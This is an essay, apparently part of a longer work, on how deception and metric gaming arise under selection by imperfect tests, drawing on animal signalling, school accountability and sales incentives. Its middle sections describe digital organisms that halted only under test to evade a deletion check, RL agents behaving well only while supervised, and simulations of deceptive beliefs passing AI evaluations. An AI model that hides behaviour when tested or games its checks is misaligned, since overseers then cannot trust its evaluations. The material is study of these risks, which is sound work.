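In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as a peacock's train are honest because they are costly. This idea, known as the handicap principle, was the leading explanation of honest signals for decades. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it is mistaken. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, support this with a general mathematical model in which an honest signal can cost its sender nothing or even benefit it directly. In the mating game, if a false display cost 1.5, every display would be true even if high-quality males could display for free, because honesty depends on what a would-be liar stands to gain and lose.

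Honesty that depends on costly signals may also be unlikely to evolve. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which a parent decides whether to feed a chick that may or may not be in need. They ran 1,000 versions with randomly chosen costs and benefits, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the versions where a costly signal could have kept chicks fully honest, honest signalling hardly ever evolved. Mixtures of true and false begging evolved considerably more often in the games that allowed them, and also prevailed when chicks had both a low-cost and a high-cost signal available. Honesty and trust can rise and fall in a cycle in these populations instead of settling at fixed levels. These are simulations of a simple game, but they suggest that where interests conflict,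 selection is more likely to produce partial honesty than complete honesty.

A signal that takes no effort or resources to make can still be honest if receivers punish liars. Számadó describes a model of fighting by the biologist Magnus Enquist, in which animals are weak or strong and can show either of two such signals. An animal that signals weakness gives way to one that signals strength, and strong animals attack any rival that also signals strength. Suppose half of all rivals are weak, the prize is worth 10, and two weak animals that fight each lose 2. An honest weak animal gets nothing from strong rivals and an average of 10/2 − 2 = 3 from weak ones, or 1.5 overall. A weak animal that bluffs takes the prize from every weak rival but loses *C* when a strong rival attacks it, for an average of (10 − *C*)/2. Bluffing therefore does better than honesty only if *C* is less than 7.

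Számadó had earlier proposed that honest and bluffing animals could coexist when fights reduce fitness by less than this kind of threshold. Other modellers disagreed, because neither honest signalling nor a mixture evolved in their simulations. Számadó's later simulations produced both, but the outcome depended heavily on the size of the fitness losses and on which strategies were present at the start. Honest signalling evolved more readily when the simulations started with a few strategies than with a random assortment. The threat of a fight can therefore keep a free signal honest, but it does not ensure that honest signalling will evolve.

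Some paper wasps may rely on punishment of this kind. More aggressive females have facial patterns that are more broken up, and a fight soon exposes a wasp whose face and behaviour don't match. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes a model inspired by these wasps, with 3,000 simulated animals in three ranks. At the start, 85% of them signalled falsely. The winner of a fight took resources from the loser, and took more if the loser had lied, so winners gained directly from punishing liars. The most severe punishment eventually eliminated deception. Under somewhat milder punishment, some deception survived, and the amount depended on the social structure.

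### Bluffing with a weak claw

Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw, which they use to attract females and to fight over burrows. A male that loses it grows another of about the same length, but lighter and weaker. Backwell and colleagues (2000) found that in *Uca annulipes* these regrown claws deterred rivals, though they never became as sturdy as the originals. In some places as many as 44% of males had a regrown claw.

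Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured the bluff in a related species near Darwin, Australia. Regrown claws pinched more weakly than original claws of the same size. Males defending a burrow against a rival with an original claw won 92 of 98 fights if their own claw was original, but only 24 of 34 if it was regrown. Intruders with regrown claws showed no such disadvantage, winning 6 of 44 fights against residents with original claws, while intruders with original claws won 6 of 98. That difference could easily be chance.

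An intruder can choose whom to challenge and leave if the fight turns serious, whereas a resident that leaves loses its burrow. *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* reports that bluffers in another fiddler crab, *Uca lactea*, pick smaller opponents and surrender when a fight escalates. Rivals limit the benefit of bluffing by sometimes fighting anyway. One male with an original claw evicted a resident whose regrown claw was 42.7% longer.

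The crabs are a well-measured case of bluffing that persists even though rivals could expose it. The frequency of bluffing can vary considerably, and the British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals* puts the share of bluffers in the Darwin population at about 7%. That share depends partly on accidents, because a crab has to lose a claw before it can bluff, and this may keep bluffers too rare for rivals to gain by testing every large claw. It is less certain that the claws are weak because bluffing is advantageous. An injured crab may only have the resources to grow a light claw, although the claw's full length is hard to explain unless size impresses rivals or females.

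### Where deception lasts

Deception is most likely to last where the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, false signals are easy to produce and hard to check, deceivers are rare, and receivers adapt slowly. None of these conditions is enough by itself to make deception last.

Conflict between sender and receiver can favour misleading signals, but it can also remove the honest signals that deception depends on. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) models plants whose roots are connected by fungi. When insects attack one plant, its neighbours often strengthen their defences, and some biologists have proposed that the attacked plant warns them. In the model, selection removes honest warnings because they help competitors. It can favour false warnings, which make competitors waste resources on defence, but it then favours plants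 that ignore warnings, so the false warnings don't last. Nobody has yet looked for false warnings in real plants. The fungus trades nutrients for the plants' carbon and does better when they are healthy, so in the model it can evolve to give true warnings and never gains by giving false ones.

Scott and colleagues contrast the plants with the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that gives alarm calls when predators approach meerkats. It sometimes gives the same call when there is no predator, then steals the food the fleeing meerkats leave behind. These false alarms can persist because they are occasional, so meerkats still benefit from fleeing when they hear the call. Calling also takes the drongo little effort, and a meerkat that stopped to check for a predator might be caught.

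Checking has a downside for birds that hunt mimics, too. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* explains that predators may taste prey when its appearance becomes an unreliable guide, but that they risk poisoning themselves. The safer it is to taste and spit out an insect, the less protection a harmless mimic gets from its colours.

A false signal can outlast the true one it copies when receivers adapt slowly. Nobody has seen a coral snake in the Sandhills of North Carolina since 1960. Local kingsnakes came to resemble coral snakes more closely in the following decades, according to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous*. If predators there kept avoiding the best copies, selection could keep improving the mimicry after the coral snakes had disappeared. The clay snakes outside the coral snakes' range suggest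 that this cannot continue indefinitely, but a receiver that adapts over generations may take many decades to catch up. A receiver that never adapts, as might be true of a fixed reward model, would leave the false signal unchecked.

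## Has deception evolved in machines that cannot reason?

Deception has evolved in simulated robots and in small programs that copy themselves. These are cleaner tests than most natural cases because experimenters can record every generation and read all the rules that control each individual. They can therefore check that it holds no beliefs about anyone. In nature, by contrast, nobody watched the firefly's false flash evolve, and it is hard to rule out that a crab with a weak claw has some sense of its own strength.

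### Robots that went dark near food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots searching for food in an arena three metres square. The food was near one corner and poison was near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also shine a blue light that the others could see. Shining it carried no penalty, but it could attract competitors, and only eight robots could fit around the food at once.

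Each robot had 33 genes. Each gene set how strongly one of 11 inputs, such as the amount of blue light in a given direction, affected one of three outputs: the speeds of the robot's two tracks and whether its light was on. A robot's behaviour was little more than a weighted sum of what its sensors detected, so it could not plan or consider what another robot might conclude.

The population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After ten trials, a program ranked all the robots by individual score, bred from the best 20% with some mixing and mutation of genes, and randomly assigned the offspring to new groups. Mitri and colleagues repeated this for 500 generations in 20 separate lines, each starting from random genes.

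The researchers first made every robot's light flash at random, so that the genes had no control over it. The light still came to indicate where the food was. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, they crowded around it, so more blue light came from that direction. The robots then evolved to move towards blue light.

In the main experiment, the genes also controlled the light. An index measured how well the blue light a robot saw predicted the direction of the food, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). By generation 16 it had reached 0.12, the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter of a robot's view about 52% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance, and equally often in each other quarter. The index then fell steeply until about generation 46, because robots that shone near the food attracted rivals, scored lower and left fewer offspring.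 After generation 52, robots were more likely to shine near the poison than near the food.

The robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. At generation 500, robots still tended to move towards blue light, though much less than when the lights flashed at random.

The pressure to hide the food weakened because it depended on how other robots responded to blue light. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots that approach it do well, so approaching spreads, and a robot that shines while feeding soon attracts rivals. As more robots stop shining near the food, approaching blue light becomes less useful and the response fades. A robot that still shines there then attracts few rivals and loses little. Eventually selection against shining is so weak that new mutations restore it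 about as fast as selection removes it.

The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not overwhelming. Selection against shining near food was stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines. In another test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual value from generation 250. Robots then shone near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected if mutation had been maintaining some of the signalling. The information did not fall, however, because more robots now reached the food, and the few that shone there were enough to reveal it. On this explanation, some signals stay honest because of mutation, rather than because of a balance of payoffs as in the mating game.

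A robot that keeps its light off at the food is like a moth camouflaged on bark, since other robots drive past without responding to it. Those who distinguish withholding information from deception would call this withholding.

### Lights in the wrong place

Two years earlier, the same group had reported behavior closer to lying in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). They used almost the same arena and controllers but compared four conditions. The robots in a group were either identical copies or unrelated, and the program bred either the best individuals or all the robots from the best groups. Each condition had 20 lines, plus 20 control lines in which the robots had no working lights.

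In three of the conditions, the lights helped the robots find food. When the groups consisted of copies and the program bred whole groups, robots in 12 lines evolved to shine near the food and approach blue light. Robots in the other eight lines shone near the poison, and in seven of those lines they avoided blue light. Both systems worked, although shining near the food brought higher scores.

In the fourth condition, unrelated robots competed as individuals, and the lights made the groups worse at finding food. Robots in every line tended to shine when they were far from food, yet in 17 of the 20 lines they moved towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that approaching blue light helped robots find food early on, when they flashed at random and most of them were near the food, and that shining elsewhere then spread because it drew rivals away. The experiment with random flashing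 supports the first part of this explanation. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits the idea that receivers were slowly adapting. They may have been slow because blue light still carried a little information about the food, as researchers found in the 2009 experiment.

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) then varied relatedness over five levels, with 30 lines at each. The light was a poor guide to food among unrelated robots and became more reliable as relatedness rose. In a control experiment with robots blind to blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to how well they fed, so its effect must have come through the signals. Unrelated robots that could see each other's lights did worse than the blind ones. A small penalty for shining left the overall pattern much the same.

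These experiments are strong evidence that false signals can evolve without intent. The evolved controllers also worked in real robots, so the behaviour does not depend on a quirk of the simulation. It does depend heavily on the conditions, because equally simple robots evolved useful signals when they shared genes or when the program bred whole groups. The robots also misled only each other. The program that chose the parents counted exactly how long each robot spent near food and poison, so the robots could not use their lights to give it a false score.

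### Organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a case, encountered by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, in which the selector itself was the receiver. Ofria was working with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made more copies. He wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations separately from the effects of faster replication, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated alone in a test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

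Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system kept them because they seemed not to replicate in the test, but in the main environment they replicated faster than their ancestors.

This meets the working definition of functional deception. The system treated fast organisms as if they were slow, and halting during the test became common because it had that effect. An organism needed only a rule to halt when certain inputs appeared, without representing the test as a test or Ofria as someone to fool.

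Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now used the randomness to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test and surviving. Deleting half of these mutants was not enough, because the survivors could still benefit from the task and pass the trait on.

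Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. He was now checking the behaviour he cared about directly, instead of a sample taken somewhere else. To avoid deletion, an organism had to actually replicate no faster than its ancestors.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) dates these events to research published in 2001 and counts them as a treacherous turn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term for an AI that behaves well while people could still stop it and reveals its real aims only when they no longer can. Bostrom's AI does this because it understands its situation. Muehlhauser uses the term more broadly, for any system that comes to detect when it is being tested and hides unwanted properties only then. Ofria's organisms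 fit the broader use, and they show that the behaviour can appear in a system that doesn't understand its situation.

This account is still an anecdote, though a first-hand one. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions, and gave co-authorship to the people whose stories they chose. The account does not give the number of runs or how often organisms evolved to halt, so it shows only that this can happen.

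Other stories in the collection involve cruder ways of passing a test. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a program that sorted numbers badly. Its repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Anyone who used it would see the fault at once. Ofria's first organisms were harder to catch because they behaved differently under test, so repeating the test would have given the same misleading result.

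More controlled attempts to produce this kind of behaviour have had mixed results. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a toy task with a supervisor that checked behaviour in simulation. In all 100 runs, an evolutionary method found the strategy of behaving well only during the check, while Q-learning, a standard learning method, misbehaved openly and was caught. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes neural networks trained by reward in simple environments where a treacherous turn would have earned more, but none appeared. The research team could easily plant one by tampering with the training data or by having the network imitate an example, so the networks were capable of the behaviour, but rewarding deception is not enough if training never produces a deceptive variant to reward.

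### A population selected by an imperfect test

Ofria's test was wrong in one particular way, whereas Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens as a test becomes a better or worse guide to what the tester wants. Each "model" in the simulation is a set of "beliefs" rather than a neural network, and each belief is a pair of numbers. The alignment signal is the belief's effect on the test score, and the true value is the good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative.

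In the simplest version, both numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

*R* = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

When the correlation ρ is zero, all four combinations of positive and negative signs are equally likely, so a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. A positive correlation makes the signs differ less often, so the share falls to about 17% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 0.8. It reaches zero only when ρ is 1, so even a very good test scores some harmful beliefs as good from the start.

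Selection then acts on whole models. A model's chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to e^(β*F*), where *F* is its test score and β is the strength of selection. If two models' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one gets, on average, about 1.1 times as many copies when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as many when β is 15.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to an average of 35%, and the average true value ended slightly below zero. As the correlation increased, the final deceptive share fell steadily, reaching zero when the correlation was perfect. Final test scores varied only from about 0.39 to 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a population with no deceptive beliefs from one in which they made up a third.

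The strength of selection had surprisingly little effect on the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21% across all the values of β that Eicher tried. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. This version had no mutation, so selection could only act on the models present at the start, and a harmful belief could spread because it happened to share a model with other beliefs that scored well.

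Nearly all the improvement from mutation was in passing the test. In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, adding mutation under strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

In the same version, when the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of beliefs, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The real increase was probably smaller. Eicher counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value as deceptive, and the neutral cluster is centred so close to zero that it probably supplied many of these too, so the true starting share was probably above 10%.

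The most useful results come from changing the test. When the correlation between signal and value improved over time, the deceptive share fell 4.4 percentage points from the baseline, but test scores fell too. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value dropped. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores. This agrees with the prediction that deception falls when the selector's information improves. However, Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear which combination matters.

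These results depend on the assumptions Eicher built into the simulation. Harmful beliefs that score well exist from the start, the simulation sets the correlation, and true value does not itself affect which models reproduce. Beliefs act independently, and all evaluators are alike. The formula for the initial share follows from the properties of normal distributions, so it isn't evidence about selection. The simulation shows what would follow if AI development resembled this process. Evidence about real AI models has to come from training them, and nobody has measured the correlation for the tests used on them.

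Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion by proof, also from strong assumptions. In this theory, AI systems design their successors, people decide how much computing resource each system gets, and that amount is the system's fitness. In general, fitness need not rise. But if it has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value it can reach. Harris then supposes that deceiving evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, in which case evolution selects for both. The conclusion about deception depends mostly on that supposition, because if deception took resources away from real capability, the fittest systems might have little of one or the other.

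Harris suggests reducing the risk by allocating resources according to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the opportunity to flatter or persuade a judge. It would not have helped Ofria, whose test was already objective. A program measured replication rates, and the organisms still got past the test.

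## What happens to test scores when schools are judged by them?

A multiple-choice test marked by a scanner is as objective as Ofria's measurements. During the 1990s, many American states and cities rewarded and punished schools according to their scores on such tests, and schools found many ways to raise them. Unlike a hoverfly, a teacher can know that the scores are misleading. Some of these methods could work without anyone knowing this, while others were fraud.

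### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to track. This law applies to sales targets and crime figures as well as tests. One of Campbell's examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions from the final test.

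Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart helped the Bank of England estimate how much money people would hold at different levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank used it to argue that interest rates could control the money supply without direct limits on lending. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that they almost always failed worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He stated this as a law in a "jocular footnote", which said that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity "for control purposes, that regularity will collapse".

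Other versions of Goodhart's law are milder. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote one in which the regularity only "will tend to collapse". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that selection on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy less accurate, even if nobody intends this. They add that the failure is often partial and that other forces can hold it back. The evidence from schools fits these milder versions better.

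### How scores can rise faster than learning

Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and a class learns 60 of them. The test has 20 questions on the same 20 topics every year. If the teacher spreads lessons evenly, the pupils know about 12 of the tested topics and 48 of the other 80. They score 60%, which is also the share of the syllabus they know. The test works well, even though it covers only a fifth of the subject.

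The teacher then notices which topics come up and moves some lessons from the other topics to those. The next class knows 18 of the tested topics and 42 of the others. It still knows 60 topics in all, but it scores 90%. Both classes would score about 60% on a second test with questions from the whole syllabus. Scores on the first test have therefore risen by 30 points with no overall rise in learning. This is score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the learning the test is meant to measure.

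Scores can also be inflated when students make real progress. If the teacher finds extra time and the class learns six more tested topics without losing any others, it knows 66 topics. Its score still rises by 30 points, but its knowledge of the syllabus rises by only 6.

### Two tests in Texas

From 1994 Texas tested pupils in most grades every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of pupils. NAEP reports no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to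 prepare their classes for it.

Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, small classes raised third graders' reading scores by about 0.25 in a well-known Tennessee study. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP, the national test, rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the gains nationwide. On TAAS, the state test, they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. The gain on the national test was less than half the gain on the state test.

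The two tests also showed different racial gaps in reading. On NAEP in 1998, white fourth graders scored on average a standard deviation higher than black fourth graders, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and had been shrinking quickly. The state's education commissioner said that Texas had been able to "close the gap in achievement" between minority and majority pupils. Officials were evidently not allowing for score inflation.

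NAEP may test different skills, and Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that does not count, but that should affect every year about equally. Some pupils got nearly every TAAS question right and had little room to improve. This would have narrowed the racial gap artificially, but it would also have made the TAAS gains look too small. Klein and colleagues could not establish the cause of the difference, though they thought narrow preparation for TAAS was a plausible explanation. They also cited studies by Daniel Koretz and others that had found score inflation elsewhere.

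The researchers had first become suspicious after a smaller study, in which they gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Among individual pupils, maths scores on TAAS had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on another maths test. Among school averages, the correlation was 0.02, although largely the same schools did well on each of the other tests. In these schools, TAAS could still help to identify the stronger pupils, but it was almost useless for identifying the stronger schools, which was one of the state's uses for it. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to show that this was true across the state.

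### Evidence of real learning

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. The TAAS gains were larger still, so this looks like the class that learned six more topics. It is less clear how much accountability contributed, since the period began two years before the state fully introduced TAAS.

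Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* says Klein and colleagues seemed to contradict that team two weeks before a presidential election. But the first team had compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. Texas pupils could have been doing better than similar pupils elsewhere while TAAS exaggerated how fast they were improving.

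In 2001 Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to test pupils and to intervene in schools that did not improve enough. *Policy Dialogue* (2022), a discussion of the system twenty years later, reports that test-based accountability had become a core feature of American schooling but that there was still nothing like a consensus about it.

### Teaching what the test asks

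A teacher who knows nothing about score inflation may still spend more time on tested topics because they come up every year and so seem important. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, point out that policymakers may want teachers to do this. If a state tests the parts of a subject that it most wants pupils to learn, a higher score means what officials think it means.

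The score misleads people if they take it as a measure of the whole subject. Officials may reward a school for progress it has not made. Families may pay more to live near it; Figlio and Getzler cite evidence that house prices respond strongly to official school grades. The score can also mislead teachers who judge their lessons by it. This meets the functional definition of deception if the teaching practices behind the score last because schools benefit from the mistake. That is likely, but the Texas figures cannot show it, because they record scores and not which practices schools kept or why.

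Coaching pupils on the form of the questions is usually more deliberate. Texas published its TAAS questions after each test, and the next year's questions were similar in wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to help raise scores. Practice on such questions can raise a pupil's score without improving their reading or maths in any other setting.

Guessing is an extreme case. Chicago's schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which had no penalty for wrong answers. With four options per question, a pupil who ran out of time with eight questions left could mark C for all of them and gain two marks on average. A penalty of a third of a mark for each wrong answer would have cancelled this gain. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) reports many classes in which almost every pupil's answers ended in a long string of the same letter. Some teachers may have taught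 this as exam technique, and others may have filled in the blanks themselves afterwards, but the answer sheets would look the same in both cases.

A teacher who advises students to guess knows that the extra marks don't reflect learning, but may not want anyone to think they do. Anyone who thinks the higher scores show better reading is still misled. If schools keep giving this advice because officials reward them for the apparent improvement, it is functional deception without an intention to deceive.

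### Choosing which pupils matter

Many accountability systems count how many pupils reach a pass mark. If the mark is 60, raising one pupil from 55 to 60 improves a school's pass rate, but raising another from 20 to 50 does not. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, found that the weakest pupils in Chicago scored no higher in maths or reading after accountability began, and that the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. They conclude that the choice of pass mark affects how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

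Teachers who ration their attention in this way probably know they are doing it. Whether they mislead anyone depends on how people read the pass rate. The rate is accurate, and an official who reads it only as a measure of how many pupils passed is not mistaken. But a parent of a weak pupil who chooses the school because it seems to be improving for everyone has been misled. The practice counts as functional deception to the extent that such mistakes sustain it, and is otherwise better described as neglect.

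Schools can also raise their average by leaving out weak pupils. If nine pupils score 70 and one scores 30, the average is 66. Exempting the weakest raises it to 70, though no pupil has learned more. Florida introduced a new test in 1996–97 and left pupils with most kinds of disability out of schools' results. Figlio and Getzler followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99 to see whether schools began to classify more of them as disabled.

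The simplest estimate is that the test raised the share of pupils in exempt categories by 5.6 percentage points. But that share was already rising before the test, from 7.3% to 8.8% in four years. When poor and better-off pupils were given separate trends, the estimated increase was 0.9 points for better-off pupils and 3.9 points larger for poor pupils, who tend to get lower scores. In the two counties that also supplied earlier test scores, the same method put that difference at only 1.6 points.

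The timing is more convincing than the size of the effect. Scores first counted in fourth grade, and the move into fourth grade was the only step in the elementary grades at which schools reclassified significantly more pupils than before. Among poor pupils who were not already exempt, the share reclassified at that step rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. In the two counties with earlier scores, schools with many poor pupils, which were most at risk from the test, also reclassified more of them.

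The state was misled if it took a higher average as evidence of better teaching. This is a stronger case of functional deception than the shift towards tested topics, because reclassification of pupils into special education increased where it would most improve a school's results. Staff must often have known that a pupil's score would no longer count. Some will also have believed that the pupil needed special education, so we cannot tell from the figures how many meant to deceive.

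No Child Left Behind later required schools to show progress for disabled pupils as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that this would give schools a reason to classify strong pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, to improve that group's results.

### Changing the answers

Some teachers and administrators in Chicago changed pupils' answers. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt examined every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa test over several years, and looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next, because changing pupils' answers doesn't teach them anything. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

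Either sign can have an innocent cause. In most classes the two were only weakly related, so a class with slightly odd answers was not much more likely than others to have had a jump in scores. But jumps were far more common among the classes with the oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt worked out how many jumps the weak relationship would predict in those classes and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The real figure is probably higher, because when they altered the data to imitate a teacher correcting six answers for half of a class, their method caught the cheating less than 60% of the time.

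In 2002 the school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. In reading, the classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points over the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest a few weeks later, the gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest.

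Whoever changed the answers knew the scores were false and wanted the district to accept them, so this was intentional deception. It also misled parents, and perhaps pupils who moved up a grade because of answers they had never given. The cheating meets the functional definition too, because it recurred and varied with what people could gain from it. Classes that cheated in a subject one year were more likely to do so the next. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Cheating then rose sharply in weak classes but not in average or strong ones. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils somewhat below the national average, whose scores a few extra marks could raise above the cutoff.

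Jacob and Levitt note that proper security during and after the test could prevent most of this at fairly low cost. It would do little about the other ways of raising scores. Their retest appears to have used another form of the Iowa test, so it could expose altered answers but not coaching. Pupils who had practised that test's style of question would have done well both times. Detecting coaching would have required a different kind of test, as NAEP was in Texas.

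## What happens when sales staff are judged by their numbers?

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because its staff had opened accounts, possibly as many as 2.1 million, that customers had not asked for. The bank had set its branches high sales targets, and some employees met them by cheating, like the teachers in Chicago who changed pupils' answers.

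Judging sales staff by their numbers gives them an incentive to behave differently. It may also change who works there through selection, if people with low numbers leave and people with high ones become managers. The two effects can occur together, but only selection could spread a misleading practice without anyone responding to a reward.

### Effort goes where the pay is

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output, although economic theory suggested that they should tie pay to results. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them.

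Suppose that a banker divides an eight-hour day between selling accounts and finding out what customers need. The bank can count accounts, but it cannot measure care. It pays a fixed wage *w* plus a commission that comes to *b* for each hour of selling, so a banker who spends *c* hours on care earns

pay = *w* + *b*(8 − *c*)

Each hour spent on care costs the banker *b* in lost commission. Even a small commission will lead a banker who finds selling and care equally tiring, and thinks only of pay, to spend no time on care. Without a commission, the banker loses nothing by dividing the day as the bank asks. If the bank can't do without care, it may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, however accurately it can count sales.

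Bankers who take some pride in looking after customers would not neglect them completely, but a higher commission would still draw effort away from care. This is a model of neglect, not deception, because every sale is real and the bank counts it correctly. The model can include deception if bankers have a third task, inventing sales, which raises the count with less effort than selling. The commission then draws effort towards fraud, unless conscience or the fear of being caught outweighs it.

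### Gaming that deceives nobody

Sales staff can also exploit a pay scheme without hiding anything. Drawing on experience in companies that sell large software systems to businesses, Kwak (2014) writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that hardly anything matters more to a salesperson than the commission rules. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a leading company in that industry, where the commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more.

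Suppose the commission rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million is negotiating another deal worth $1 million. The deal would earn them $150,000 if it closed this quarter, but only $50,000 if it were their first sale of the next. If a 20% discount persuades the customer to sign now, the salesperson still gets $120,000, while the company loses $200,000 in revenue.

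Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when the scheme gave them a reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin checked whether the company was deliberately charging different customers different prices, and ruled this out.

The customer in the example knows the price, and the company knows what it sold and when. A salesperson might lie to a manager about why the discount was necessary, but the scheme rewards an early sale either way. So staff can game a measure without deceiving anyone, even when doing so costs the company money or makes the measure a worse guide to performance, as Goodhart's law predicts.

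### The targets at Wells Fargo

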